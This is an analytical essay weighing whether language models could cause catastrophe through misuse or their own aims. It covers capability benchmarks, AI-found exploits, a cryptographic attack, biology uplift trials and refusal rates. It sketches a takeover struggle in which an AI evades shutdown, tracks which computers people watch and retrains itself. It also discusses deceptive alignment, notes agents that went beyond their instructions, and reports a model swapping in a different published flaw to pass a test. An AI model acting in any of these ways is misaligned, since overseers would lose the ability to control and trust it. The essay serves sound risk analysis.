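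One commenter cited a new mathematical system as evidence that models could teach themselves. Byrnes replied that the system used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to tell good arguments from bad, whereas people developed mathematics for centuries without one. That is a fair point about human learning, but it doesn't count against the present recipe, which can include Lean in the scaffolding. Self-training is more doubtful in subjects where no program can check the answer.

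### Does a catastrophe require continual learning?

Someone who wants help making a known pathogen or breaking into a computer mainly needs knowledge that people have already written down, and a model can learn that in pretraining. Continual learning would matter for a weapon that required entirely new science, but most of the misuse people fear doesn't require new science.

Models could also speed up AI research without continual learning, if most of that research recombines existing ideas and each new generation of models learns the results of the last. Byrnes expects that someone will eventually invent real continual learning, and models with fixed weights could help by writing code and running experiments.

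The strongest argument that a dangerous system would need to update its weights is that it might face a long struggle for control. People trying to shut it down would change their defences and invent new ones, and the system would have to keep up for months or years. It could write down much of what it needed, such as passwords or which computers people were watching. But the agents in *Continual Learning Bench* often clung to early mistakes, which would be a serious handicap against opponents who kept changing their methods. A system that had captured enough computing power could try to retrain itself, but it would have to decide which of its own conclusions to train on. These difficulties would not protect people from a system that did its damage within a few days.

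## Does training on text leave these models too limited to be dangerous?

A machine could fall well short of human intelligence and still help someone cause a catastrophe. People who think current methods are harmless often cite four prominent researchers who have written mostly about intelligence. Each argues that language models lack something more text won't supply: a grasp of the physical world (Yann LeCun), goals and experience (Richard Sutton), the ability to adapt to what is new (François Chollet), or reliability (Gary Marcus).

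### A hundred terabytes of text

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years before he left to found AMI, which builds "world models". These are systems meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun considers language models useful but doesn't expect them to lead to real intelligence.

Apart from his argument about accumulating errors, LeCun's best-known argument that training on text limits these models compares the amount of text they train on with the amount of visual data a child receives. It appeared again in November in 杨 (2026), *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report on one of his interviews. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text that is publicly available online. At about three bytes per token, that is roughly 100 terabytes, which would take a person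 thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, so the child has also received roughly 100 terabytes. LeCun concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone, because text captures only a narrow and abstract part of what people know.

The arithmetic is roughly right. The text takes up between 60 and 90 terabytes, and the child's visual input about 115. But bytes measure how much storage a recording needs, which is a poor guide to how much anyone can learn from it. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes by this measure, as much as 2.4 billion tokens of text, or roughly 20,000 books. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier. Text is much less repetitive, because writers have already summarised a lot. Children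 born blind miss all of this visual data and still learn to talk and reason.

If the number of bytes were the obstacle, developers could also remove it easily. YouTube has said that users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute, so about every half hour the site receives as many hours of video as a four-year-old has spent awake. The leading models already train on images as well as text, and pretraining on both is still the current method.

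LeCun has a better argument that doesn't depend on the calculation. A child who pushes a cup off a table learns what pushing does and can repeat it to check, but training on text or video doesn't give a model that chance.

### Goals and experience

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, makes this point central to his case. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models imitate what people say without a goal of their own. He said that predicting the next token doesn't count as a goal because it changes nothing in the world, and that models get no correction from the world while people are using them. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which he wrote with David Silver in 2025, proposes agents that would learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions over long stretches of time.

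This is a fair description of a base model. It fits a coding agent less well, because reinforcement learning has changed the agent's weights according to whether its own attempts passed the tests. That is experience in Sutton's sense, although a developer chose the goal and the episodes are short. The main part of his objection that remains is that the model stops learning when the developer releases it, which is again the problem of continual learning.

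The objection that language models lack goals offers little reassurance. Someone who asks a model for help with a weapon already has a goal, so the model doesn't need one of its own. And if language models do lack goals, the agents Sutton wants instead would presumably be harder to control.

### Games without instructions

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this view, a model that does a task well after practising it a million times shows little intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, applies this idea to language models in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It accepts that models trained to reason can automate work, but only in fields they already know and where answers can be checked exactly. It concludes that their reasoning, unlike a person's, is tied to their knowledge.

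The paper introduces a benchmark designed to make such knowledge useless. Each environment is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with at least six levels. The player can press a few keys and click on cells, but receives no instructions, not even about what counts as winning. The designers used only ideas that people acquire very early, such as objects, gravity and symmetry, and avoided letters, numbers and anything resembling an existing game. They also checked whether the games were too similar to each other. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

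The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with the median person who finished the level. The ratio is squared, so an AI that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1 per cent for that level, as eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* explains. The count includes only moves in the game, not thinking.

People can solve all of these games, but in March 2026 no leading model scored above 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found little improvement in the next generation. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8 per cent. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that score scandalous and took it as a sign that such models have plenty of knowledge but little fluid intelligence. GPT-6 Astra followed soon afterwards.

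| Model | Standard software | Software that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The jump from 7.8 to 99.9 per cent that OpenAI advertised therefore combines a change of model with a change of software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two columns differ. With the standard software, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the other software, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software compresses long conversations. The estimate of about 30 per cent for Sol comes from a remark by OpenAI, which a Hacker News commenter, intenex, quoted in complaining that the company's chart was misleading. The complaint is justified, because the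 scores rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent with the standard software and from about 30 to 99.9 per cent with the other.

The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in the other direction. If the harness had produced the score, Sol should also have come close to 99.9 per cent with it. Chollet had raised a more interesting form of this doubt in the spring, saying that models performed well only when people built elaborate scaffolding around them, and that the intelligence was in the scaffolding. That is a good objection to software written for a particular set of puzzles, but not to this harness, which stores the model's reasoning and contains nothing about the games. OpenAI notes that its changes did not specifically target the benchmark. In a separate trial where Astra could run code, it wrote its own tools for each game, including a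 maze solver to which it later added rules for combat and moving patrols.

The 99.9 per cent figure is the right one for judging what the current approach can do, since that approach includes scaffolding, while the 62.7 per cent figure is better for comparing different companies' models.

Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines learned to finish the games. Astra worked out the rules of each game and wrote them down in its own shorthand. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the turn, the player's position, what the player was carrying and the direction it faced.

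ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and a step change in what leading models can do. It did not call Astra an AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike the real world. Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

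The games may not have been entirely new to Astra. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained earlier models on so many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 that the tests left little to work out. Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own colour code although the prompt never mentioned it. A developer could also generate practice games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. But Astra had to find the rules of each private game by playing it, so the claim that these models can only retrieve what they have seen is no longer tenable. Outside small, well-defined environments, they may still adapt less flexibly than people.

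Chollet's earlier statements are also easy to misquote as evidence against current methods. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* said that the improvement "proves that architecture is everything", and that more computing power would not have got GPT-4 to the same result. But the change was largely in reasoning training, which is a form of finetuning. So Chollet's side was right that larger-scale pretraining wasn't enough, but this isn't evidence against pretraining and finetuning together.

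### A counterexample in five pages

Mathematics is a harder test of novelty than a game because nobody knows the answer beforehand. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an article on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, gives the background.

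When a globe spins, almost every point moves, but points on the axis stay on the axis. The axis is an invariant subspace, a part of the space that the operation never moves points out of. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions greater than one, every linear operation has at least one invariant subspace besides the origin and the whole space. The problem was whether the same holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the most direct extension of ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, for linear operations that can't stretch vectors without limit. There, the subspace must also be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence in it. The paper constructs an operation with no such subspace, so the answer is no. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

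Neither the question nor the general plan required a new concept. By the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operations of this kind on other infinite-dimensional spaces, so specialists knew what a counterexample might look like. Five pages can hold an ingenious construction, but hardly a new branch of mathematics. Claude most likely combined known ideas in a new way, though short papers have introduced lasting concepts before, and mathematicians may take a while to decide whether this one does. Either way, many capable people had the same ideas available for about 40 years without finding this combination. The model may only recombine what it has read, but that is not reassuring if the recombinations include things that experts missed. Models have already found new weaknesses in cryptographic schemes in much the same way.

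The result is also one of several. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the proof checker Lean. Progress was fast but patchy. In September, Astra was the only model to solve any of the 68 open problems in a benchmark drawn from the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions, and it solved two in the scored run. Pixel Magazine reports that each attempt cost up to $300, and that more than $220,000 was spent on further, unscored runs.

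These results fit the foundation's account of where models succeed, since models have read a great deal of mathematics and a program can check a proof. They fit less well with a view that 杨 attributes to Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, that language models can't replace human genius because they lack its creative leaps. Zahavy thinks an AI should build physical intuition in a simulated world before it derives formulas. Claude, at least, produced its counterexample without such practice. But none of these results is a theory that changes the questions scientists ask, so the sceptics may still be right about that kind of work.

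### Counting coffee mugs

Marcus has campaigned for almost a decade for AI that builds explicit symbolic models of the world. When Astra appeared to do this in the ARC-AGI-3 games, he felt vindicated. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the key question was how robust the ability is, and predicted many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Kelly and colleagues measured robustness on easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of the 136 questions comes in four slightly different versions, and the main measure is the chance that a model gets all four right on four attempts each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single attempt but averaged 85.8 per cent on the stricter measure.

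That decline isn't catastrophic. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would get 16 in a row right only 61 per cent of the time. The errors cluster, as they do on METR's tasks. If models simply couldn't count or read a picture, one might expect the errors to cluster by skill, but they don't. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any failure had failures in only one version, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A model's success on one question therefore doesn't guarantee success on a nearly identical one, which makes it harder to decide whether to trust the model.

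Errors in visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers across all 18 models, which is the best evidence here for LeCun. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon barely helped with vision, where its consistency rose from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent, but on mathematics and procedures its consistency rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent. In another 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model made the kind of mistake Chollet would predict, either solving a familiar version of a puzzle and overlooking a changed detail or accepting a false premise.

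However, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, so the test exaggerates how often models fail at simple things. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids part of this problem by choosing 2,876 visual questions for being easy for people, and it also finds consistent weaknesses. The human raters in *Humanity's First Exam* made mistakes too. They answered 90.8 per cent of the final questions correctly, and they were not asked the same question 16 times. They were weakest where the models were strongest, for instance at logical deduction. Models clearly differ from people, but it is harder to show that they are worse.

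The visual weakness also seems to be shrinking. On the visual questions, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was fully consistent 73.9 per cent of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, 90.2 per cent. With improvement this fast, the weakness doesn't look like a permanent consequence of learning from text.

Robots are better evidence for LeCun, since the web contains no trillion-token record of how hands move. Developers have applied the same approach to robots, finetuning models pretrained on images and text to produce motor commands. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed these robots tidying unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, with frequent mistakes. That October, the robot maker 1X began taking orders for its household robot Neo and planned to have remote human operators guide it through chores it hadn't learned. These examples are more than a year old in a fast-moving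 field, but the robots were far behind what models of the same year could do with software.

### Which critics say the models are safe?

LeCun comes closest to arguing that training on text leaves these models too limited to be dangerous. His calculation is only about human-level AI, but in 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S.", and he has often said that language models are less intelligent than a cat. The comparison with a cat supports his dismissal of the threat only if a system must understand the world roughly as animals do before it can do great harm. That assumption is at least plausible for an AI trying to take and keep control. It would need power stations and chip factories, and without capable robots it would have to get people to run them through persuasion, payment or deception.

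The assumption looks wrong for misuse. A person who wants to attack a computer network supplies the goal, carries out any physical steps, and can discard failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra was fully consistent on only 83.4 per cent of the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, yet it reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety framework. A cat understands the physical world far better than the model does, but breaking into a hardened browser doesn't require that understanding.

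Marcus reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to LeCun's. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he wrote of the new risks Astra might bring, "I doubt the world is ready." He sees unreliability itself as a hazard. A company might see a model prove a theorem, put it in charge of something important, and discover too late that it answers the familiar version of a question even when a detail has changed.

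Sutton thinks language models are the wrong route to intelligence, but that doesn't mean he thinks AI is harmless. In the same interview, he argued that digital or augmented minds would inevitably succeed present-day humans. Chollet argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion was implausible, but his reasons applied to any self-improving machine and were unrelated to training on text. In a paper, his foundation predicts that agents built on today's models will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy.

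## Can people use these models to cause a catastrophe?

A person who wants to cause mass harm usually gets stuck at a particular stage, and how much a model raises their chance of success depends on whether it helps there. Suppose an attack has five stages that must all succeed, and the attacker has an 80 per cent chance at each of four stages but only a 1 per cent chance at the remaining one. The overall chance of success is about 0.4 per cent. A model that made the four easier stages certain would raise this only to 1 per cent, while one that raised only the hard stage's chance to 20 per cent would bring the total to about 8 per cent, a twentyfold increase.

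A misused model can therefore be dangerous without general intelligence or aims of its own. A single skill is enough if it is the one attackers lack. But a model can be excellent at most stages of an attack and add very little danger if attackers still fail at another stage. The danger depends partly on who uses the model, and the evidence for attacks on computer networks is quite different from the evidence for attacks with pathogens.

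### Breaking into well-defended software

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. A model also reaches the Critical level if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

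On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach this level.

The best evidence came from two long tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The finished attack ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. In the other test, Astra took less than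 12 hours to find a way from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI also explains why Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence than it looks. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. The table gives results for that version, two other tests OpenAI ran, and three by the security company Irregular.

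| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | Exploit newly disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in a wide range of software | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through software similar to OpenAI's own internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Attack current products with no planted flaws | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
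| CyScenarioBench | Carry out a long attack with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion tasks | Avoid detection | 51% | 52% |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved none of the hardest FrontierCyber challenges and that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The browser attack in Irregular's tests worked only because the testers had switched off one layer of protection, the content sandbox. In OpenAI's test, Astra got through the sandbox too. Astra had more time and dozens of helper agents in that test, which may explain the difference, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI withheld the names of the products while their makers fixed the flaws.

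Two targets are also too few to establish the "many" in the first condition. OpenAI evidently judged that a model able to break one hardened browser and one hardened operating system could break others. That seems a sensible precaution, although Irregular's results suggest that the best-defended systems may still withstand attack. The rating also had a downside for OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and its release to strengthen the safeguards, though a company might gain from advertising a frighteningly capable model.

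Anthropic had reported similar abilities five months earlier. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* (Borah, 2026) reports that Mythos turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 working exploits, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship model.

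Mythos was less successful against the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. It found many flaws there, including some that an attacker could trigger from another computer. But Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic's Mythos is here* points out that after several thousand scans, Mythos had failed to exploit any of them remotely. It succeeded only when it started with an account on the machine, as Astra did in OpenAI's test.

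The UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's conclusion that the gains in cyber ability were not confined to one family of models. The gains are therefore unlikely to depend on a special feature of one company's network. A more obvious explanation is that every leading developer trains its models on programming tasks that software can score and runs them in a loop that lets them use tools.

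### A flaw in the mathematics

Most exploits depend on a programmer's mistake. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack on the mathematics of HAWK, a digital signature scheme used to prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find until Mythos Preview found one. This reduced the estimated work needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The designers would have had to double the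 key size to restore the intended security, which would have removed much of the reason to use HAWK.

The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage, a sum that a criminal group could raise. The researcher who worked with Mythos knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Even so, the work produced a result that specialists had missed. This is close to a demonstration of uplift, although there was no control group.

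Nobody lost any security as a result. No product used HAWK, its larger keys were still impractical to break, and its designers withdrew it. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, rightly considers this a success for the review process. Anthropic's other main result, on the cipher AES, was even further from practical use. Mythos sped up the best attack on a weakened version, which has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, by a factor of 200 to 800. But the attacker would still need the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which is impossible.

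Anthropic could confirm that the HAWK attack worked by running it, but two researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the AES method was correct. Checking is a smaller obstacle for a criminal than for a scientist, since a criminal can test a practical attack by trying it.

### From an exploit to a disaster

OpenAI describes three cyber catastrophes that its safeguards should prevent: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack that disrupts industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs many billions of dollars. No published test shows a model carrying out any of these against real defences.

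Cyberattacks are probably the closest to causing a catastrophe. According to Irregular, Astra found a zero-day in a widely used database system and wrote an exploit that could run commands on a vulnerable server over a network. Still, even very destructive attacks have fallen well short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI counts as severe harm. US officials estimate that NotPetya, a self-spreading attack in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage. An attacker who wanted to black out a country for weeks would have to understand its particular equipment, stay hidden long enough to reach it, and keep the power off while engineers tried to restore it. Astra scored almost the same as its predecessor on evasion, so if staying hidden is the step that stops attackers, its better exploits would help them less than its other scores suggest.

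Access is another obstacle. The version of Astra on general release will review and patch code but refuses to write even a demonstration exploit, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI gives fuller access to selected testers and defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prompts designed to get around refusals, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try many times, so the remaining 8.5 per cent would be a lot if refusals were the only protection, but separate systems also monitor conversations and block accounts. These measures reduce the danger from the product on sale, but not from a stolen copy of the underlying model or a similar model without safeguards.

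### Pathogens and laboratory skill

In biology, the hardest stage may be the hands-on lab work. A researcher recalls in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a person who has the right answer may still be unable to do the lab work it calls for.

The researcher tested this with Active Site, a research organisation. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the study as the largest and longest in-person trial of its kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together stood in for the work of making a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google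 DeepMind, with the models' safety filters off.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports as its main result that 5.2 per cent of the group with models completed the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the group without, a difference well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759). Only about four people in the first group and five in the second completed them. A rough 95 per cent interval calculated from those counts puts the chance of finishing with models anywhere from about a fifth of the chance without them to nearly three times it.

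On the smaller tasks, however, the group with models did better on 16 of 17 measures. In a statistical analysis of how far people progressed, the probability that the models had helped was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task. The 16 results came from the same people, so they are much weaker evidence than 16 separate experiments would be. The models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, but a tenfold uplift, which one might have feared from the benchmark scores, looks very unlikely.

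*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity problems to solve at a computer rather than in a lab, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Despite the models' ordinary safeguards, novices with language models were roughly four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat human experts on most of the task sets that had expert scores.

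The two studies are easy to reconcile if models are much better at supplying knowledge than manual skill. They do not establish how much manual skill matters to a real attacker, who could take longer than eight weeks, hire help or already work in a laboratory.

OpenAI's own evaluations of Astra depend on written questions too. They compare its answers with a standard based on human experts.

| What the questions cover | Standard for comparison | Astra | Astra, if refusals count as correct |
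|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound on Astra's ability, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may be able to answer them. Astra passes three of the four standards with this adjustment and two without it. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, the level at which a model could help a novice with a known pathogen, but says laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion.

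*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novices are the wrong people to test. Experts are already more likely to succeed, so a modest uplift for them could matter more and would come sooner. This is a strong reason not to take much comfort from the trial. An expert already has the skill that held the novices back, so help with another stage of the work could make a large difference.

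OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that completes the whole process without a human. Astra reached none of the four thresholds that OpenAI uses as warning signs. One of them is for a test of predictions about harmless viral shells used in gene therapy. Astra scored 0.528 on that test, below the threshold of 0.600 and close to GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier score of 0.529. The thresholds are preliminary, and three of them rest partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so a model that scores just below one isn't necessarily safe.

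Astra did no better than Sol on that test, although it more than doubled several of Sol's cyber scores. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, Astra got record scores on virology troubleshooting but scored lower than Sol on two other sets of questions. One likely reason for the smaller improvement in biology is that a model can get feedback within seconds on whether an exploit worked, while a biological experiment takes days or weeks and needs someone to do it. If so, laboratory skill will probably remain a barrier for novices for longer than coding skill did. But the trial can't show how much longer, and the models it used were more than a year older than Astra.

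### Slow adoption and defenders with the same tools

A person can accept everything above and still expect no catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their argument is about the world the models are released into, and it doesn't assume a limit to what transformers can do.

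They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, explains their three stages. Invention produces a better model, such as a new language model. Innovation turns it into a useful product, such as a legal research tool, and diffusion spreads that product through society, as when law firms are persuaded to rely on the tool. Diffusion is much slower because firms have to retrain people, rewrite procedures and satisfy regulators. Some work, such as testing a drug on patients, also takes time in the physical world however capable the software is.

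If this is right, society has time to notice new dangers and adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor also trust resilience, meaning defences that work no matter who has the technology, more than efforts to keep models from people who would misuse them. They stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

Events in 2026 support this view. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's security blog, reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox and fixed them. Nobody yet depended on HAWK when its weakness was discovered. Astra wrote patches for the flaws it had found after attacking the browser and the operating system.

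*Cybersecurity after Mythos* explains how defenders might gain an advantage over attackers. Mythos found several hundred flaws in Firefox but only one old flaw in some of the most thoroughly tested software. We would expect this if each additional flaw is harder to find than the last. Defenders who get a strong model first can remove the easy flaws, so attackers who get it later will find far fewer. The essay adds that most security problems don't involve zero-days, so a larger supply of them may change less than the headlines suggest.

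However, a fix only protects computers whose owners install it. Attackers can also use a published fix to find out where the flaw was. A model tested on ExploitBench starts from almost the same position, because it receives a description of the flaw and the change that repaired it. Astra's results there suggest that models will shorten the time an attacker needs to turn a fix into an exploit. Even before this, people who run computers were often too slow to install fixes. WannaCry, the worm that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

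*Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software on it depends on something older than the iPhone. The owner needs a budget and several approvals to replace it, while an attacker needs neither to exploit it. According to Anthropic, models now find so many bugs that the people who verify and repair them struggle to keep up.

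The attackers' advantage is hard to measure reliably. Some industry reports say that the time from disclosure to attack has fallen to minutes, but *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* (2026) finds a serious problem in the method probably behind this claim. Even an attacker who needs a week is a concern if owners take months to install a fix.

The defenders' head start is also limited, because the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only some months behind the leading ones. Anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals, and no company is monitoring the conversation. Restrictions on Mythos and Astra therefore protect the public mainly until an open model catches up. A few months is enough time for Mozilla, whose browser can update itself, but may be far too little for the airport.

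The argument from slow adoption has a more basic weakness when applied to misuse. A technology takes a long time to change an economy because millions of people have to change how they work, but an attack needs only one group to adopt the model, and that group has no regulator or legal department to satisfy. An epidemic it caused would also reach people who had never used AI. The physical bottlenecks are a better defence, and they seem to be real in biology, at least for novices.

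Narayanan and Kapoor have moved some way towards this position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), written after several cases in which agents went beyond their instructions, they concede that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now consider cyberoffence an urgent risk because its unusual properties let agents carry it out on their own. They think it plausible that better agents will upset the balance between attack and defence, though they aren't certain. They still maintain that much of their framework has held up. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan records telling a conference in July that the framework would remain correct unless there was some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

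By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were still arguing, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that people and organisations would set the pace of change. But they expected highly capable models to remain widely available, and called resilience the most neglected part of the response. Sceptics about foundation models say that the tools can't do catastrophic harm, whereas Kapoor and his colleagues say that society can withstand dangerous tools if it prepares. That preparation needs funding, and they acknowledge in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, another essay for the Knight Institute, that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it.

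## Would a finetuned language model pursue harmful aims of its own?

A model could be dangerous without anyone misusing it if it had harmful aims of its own and acted on them against the wishes of the people in charge. A bad act in a test does not show that a model has a lasting aim, or that it could keep power while people tried to take it back. For example, a model that cheats on a hard problem may have no aim beyond finishing it, and may be easy to switch off.

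### Why imitation might keep a model harmless

A base model continues whatever text it gets. It may write a smuggler's plans when given the start of a thriller, or describe the smuggler's arrest when given the start of a police report. It gains nothing if the smuggler succeeds. Some alignment researchers therefore call the model a simulator and distinguish it from the characters it produces, which may have goals but last only as long as the text involves them.

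Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the fullest defence of this view in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that a system trained only to imitate people would very likely not wipe out humanity. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had that control. A system that took control and accepted human extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person, so training that improves the imitation should make this behaviour less likely.

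Cohen and Hutter also answer six opposing arguments. One, deceptive alignment, supposes that a part of the network has its own goal, realises that it is in training, and imitates people well only so that training won't change it, then acts on its goal after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would have no reason to believe in a world that continues after the next weight update, since its only job is to improve one prediction. They add that during training it would only approve the output of another part that works out what a human would do, so they expect training to replace it with something simpler or more useful.

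In another of the six, a model continues a story about an AI taking over the world and ends up acting the story out. They answer that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a good imitation of their writing won't contain a plan that works.

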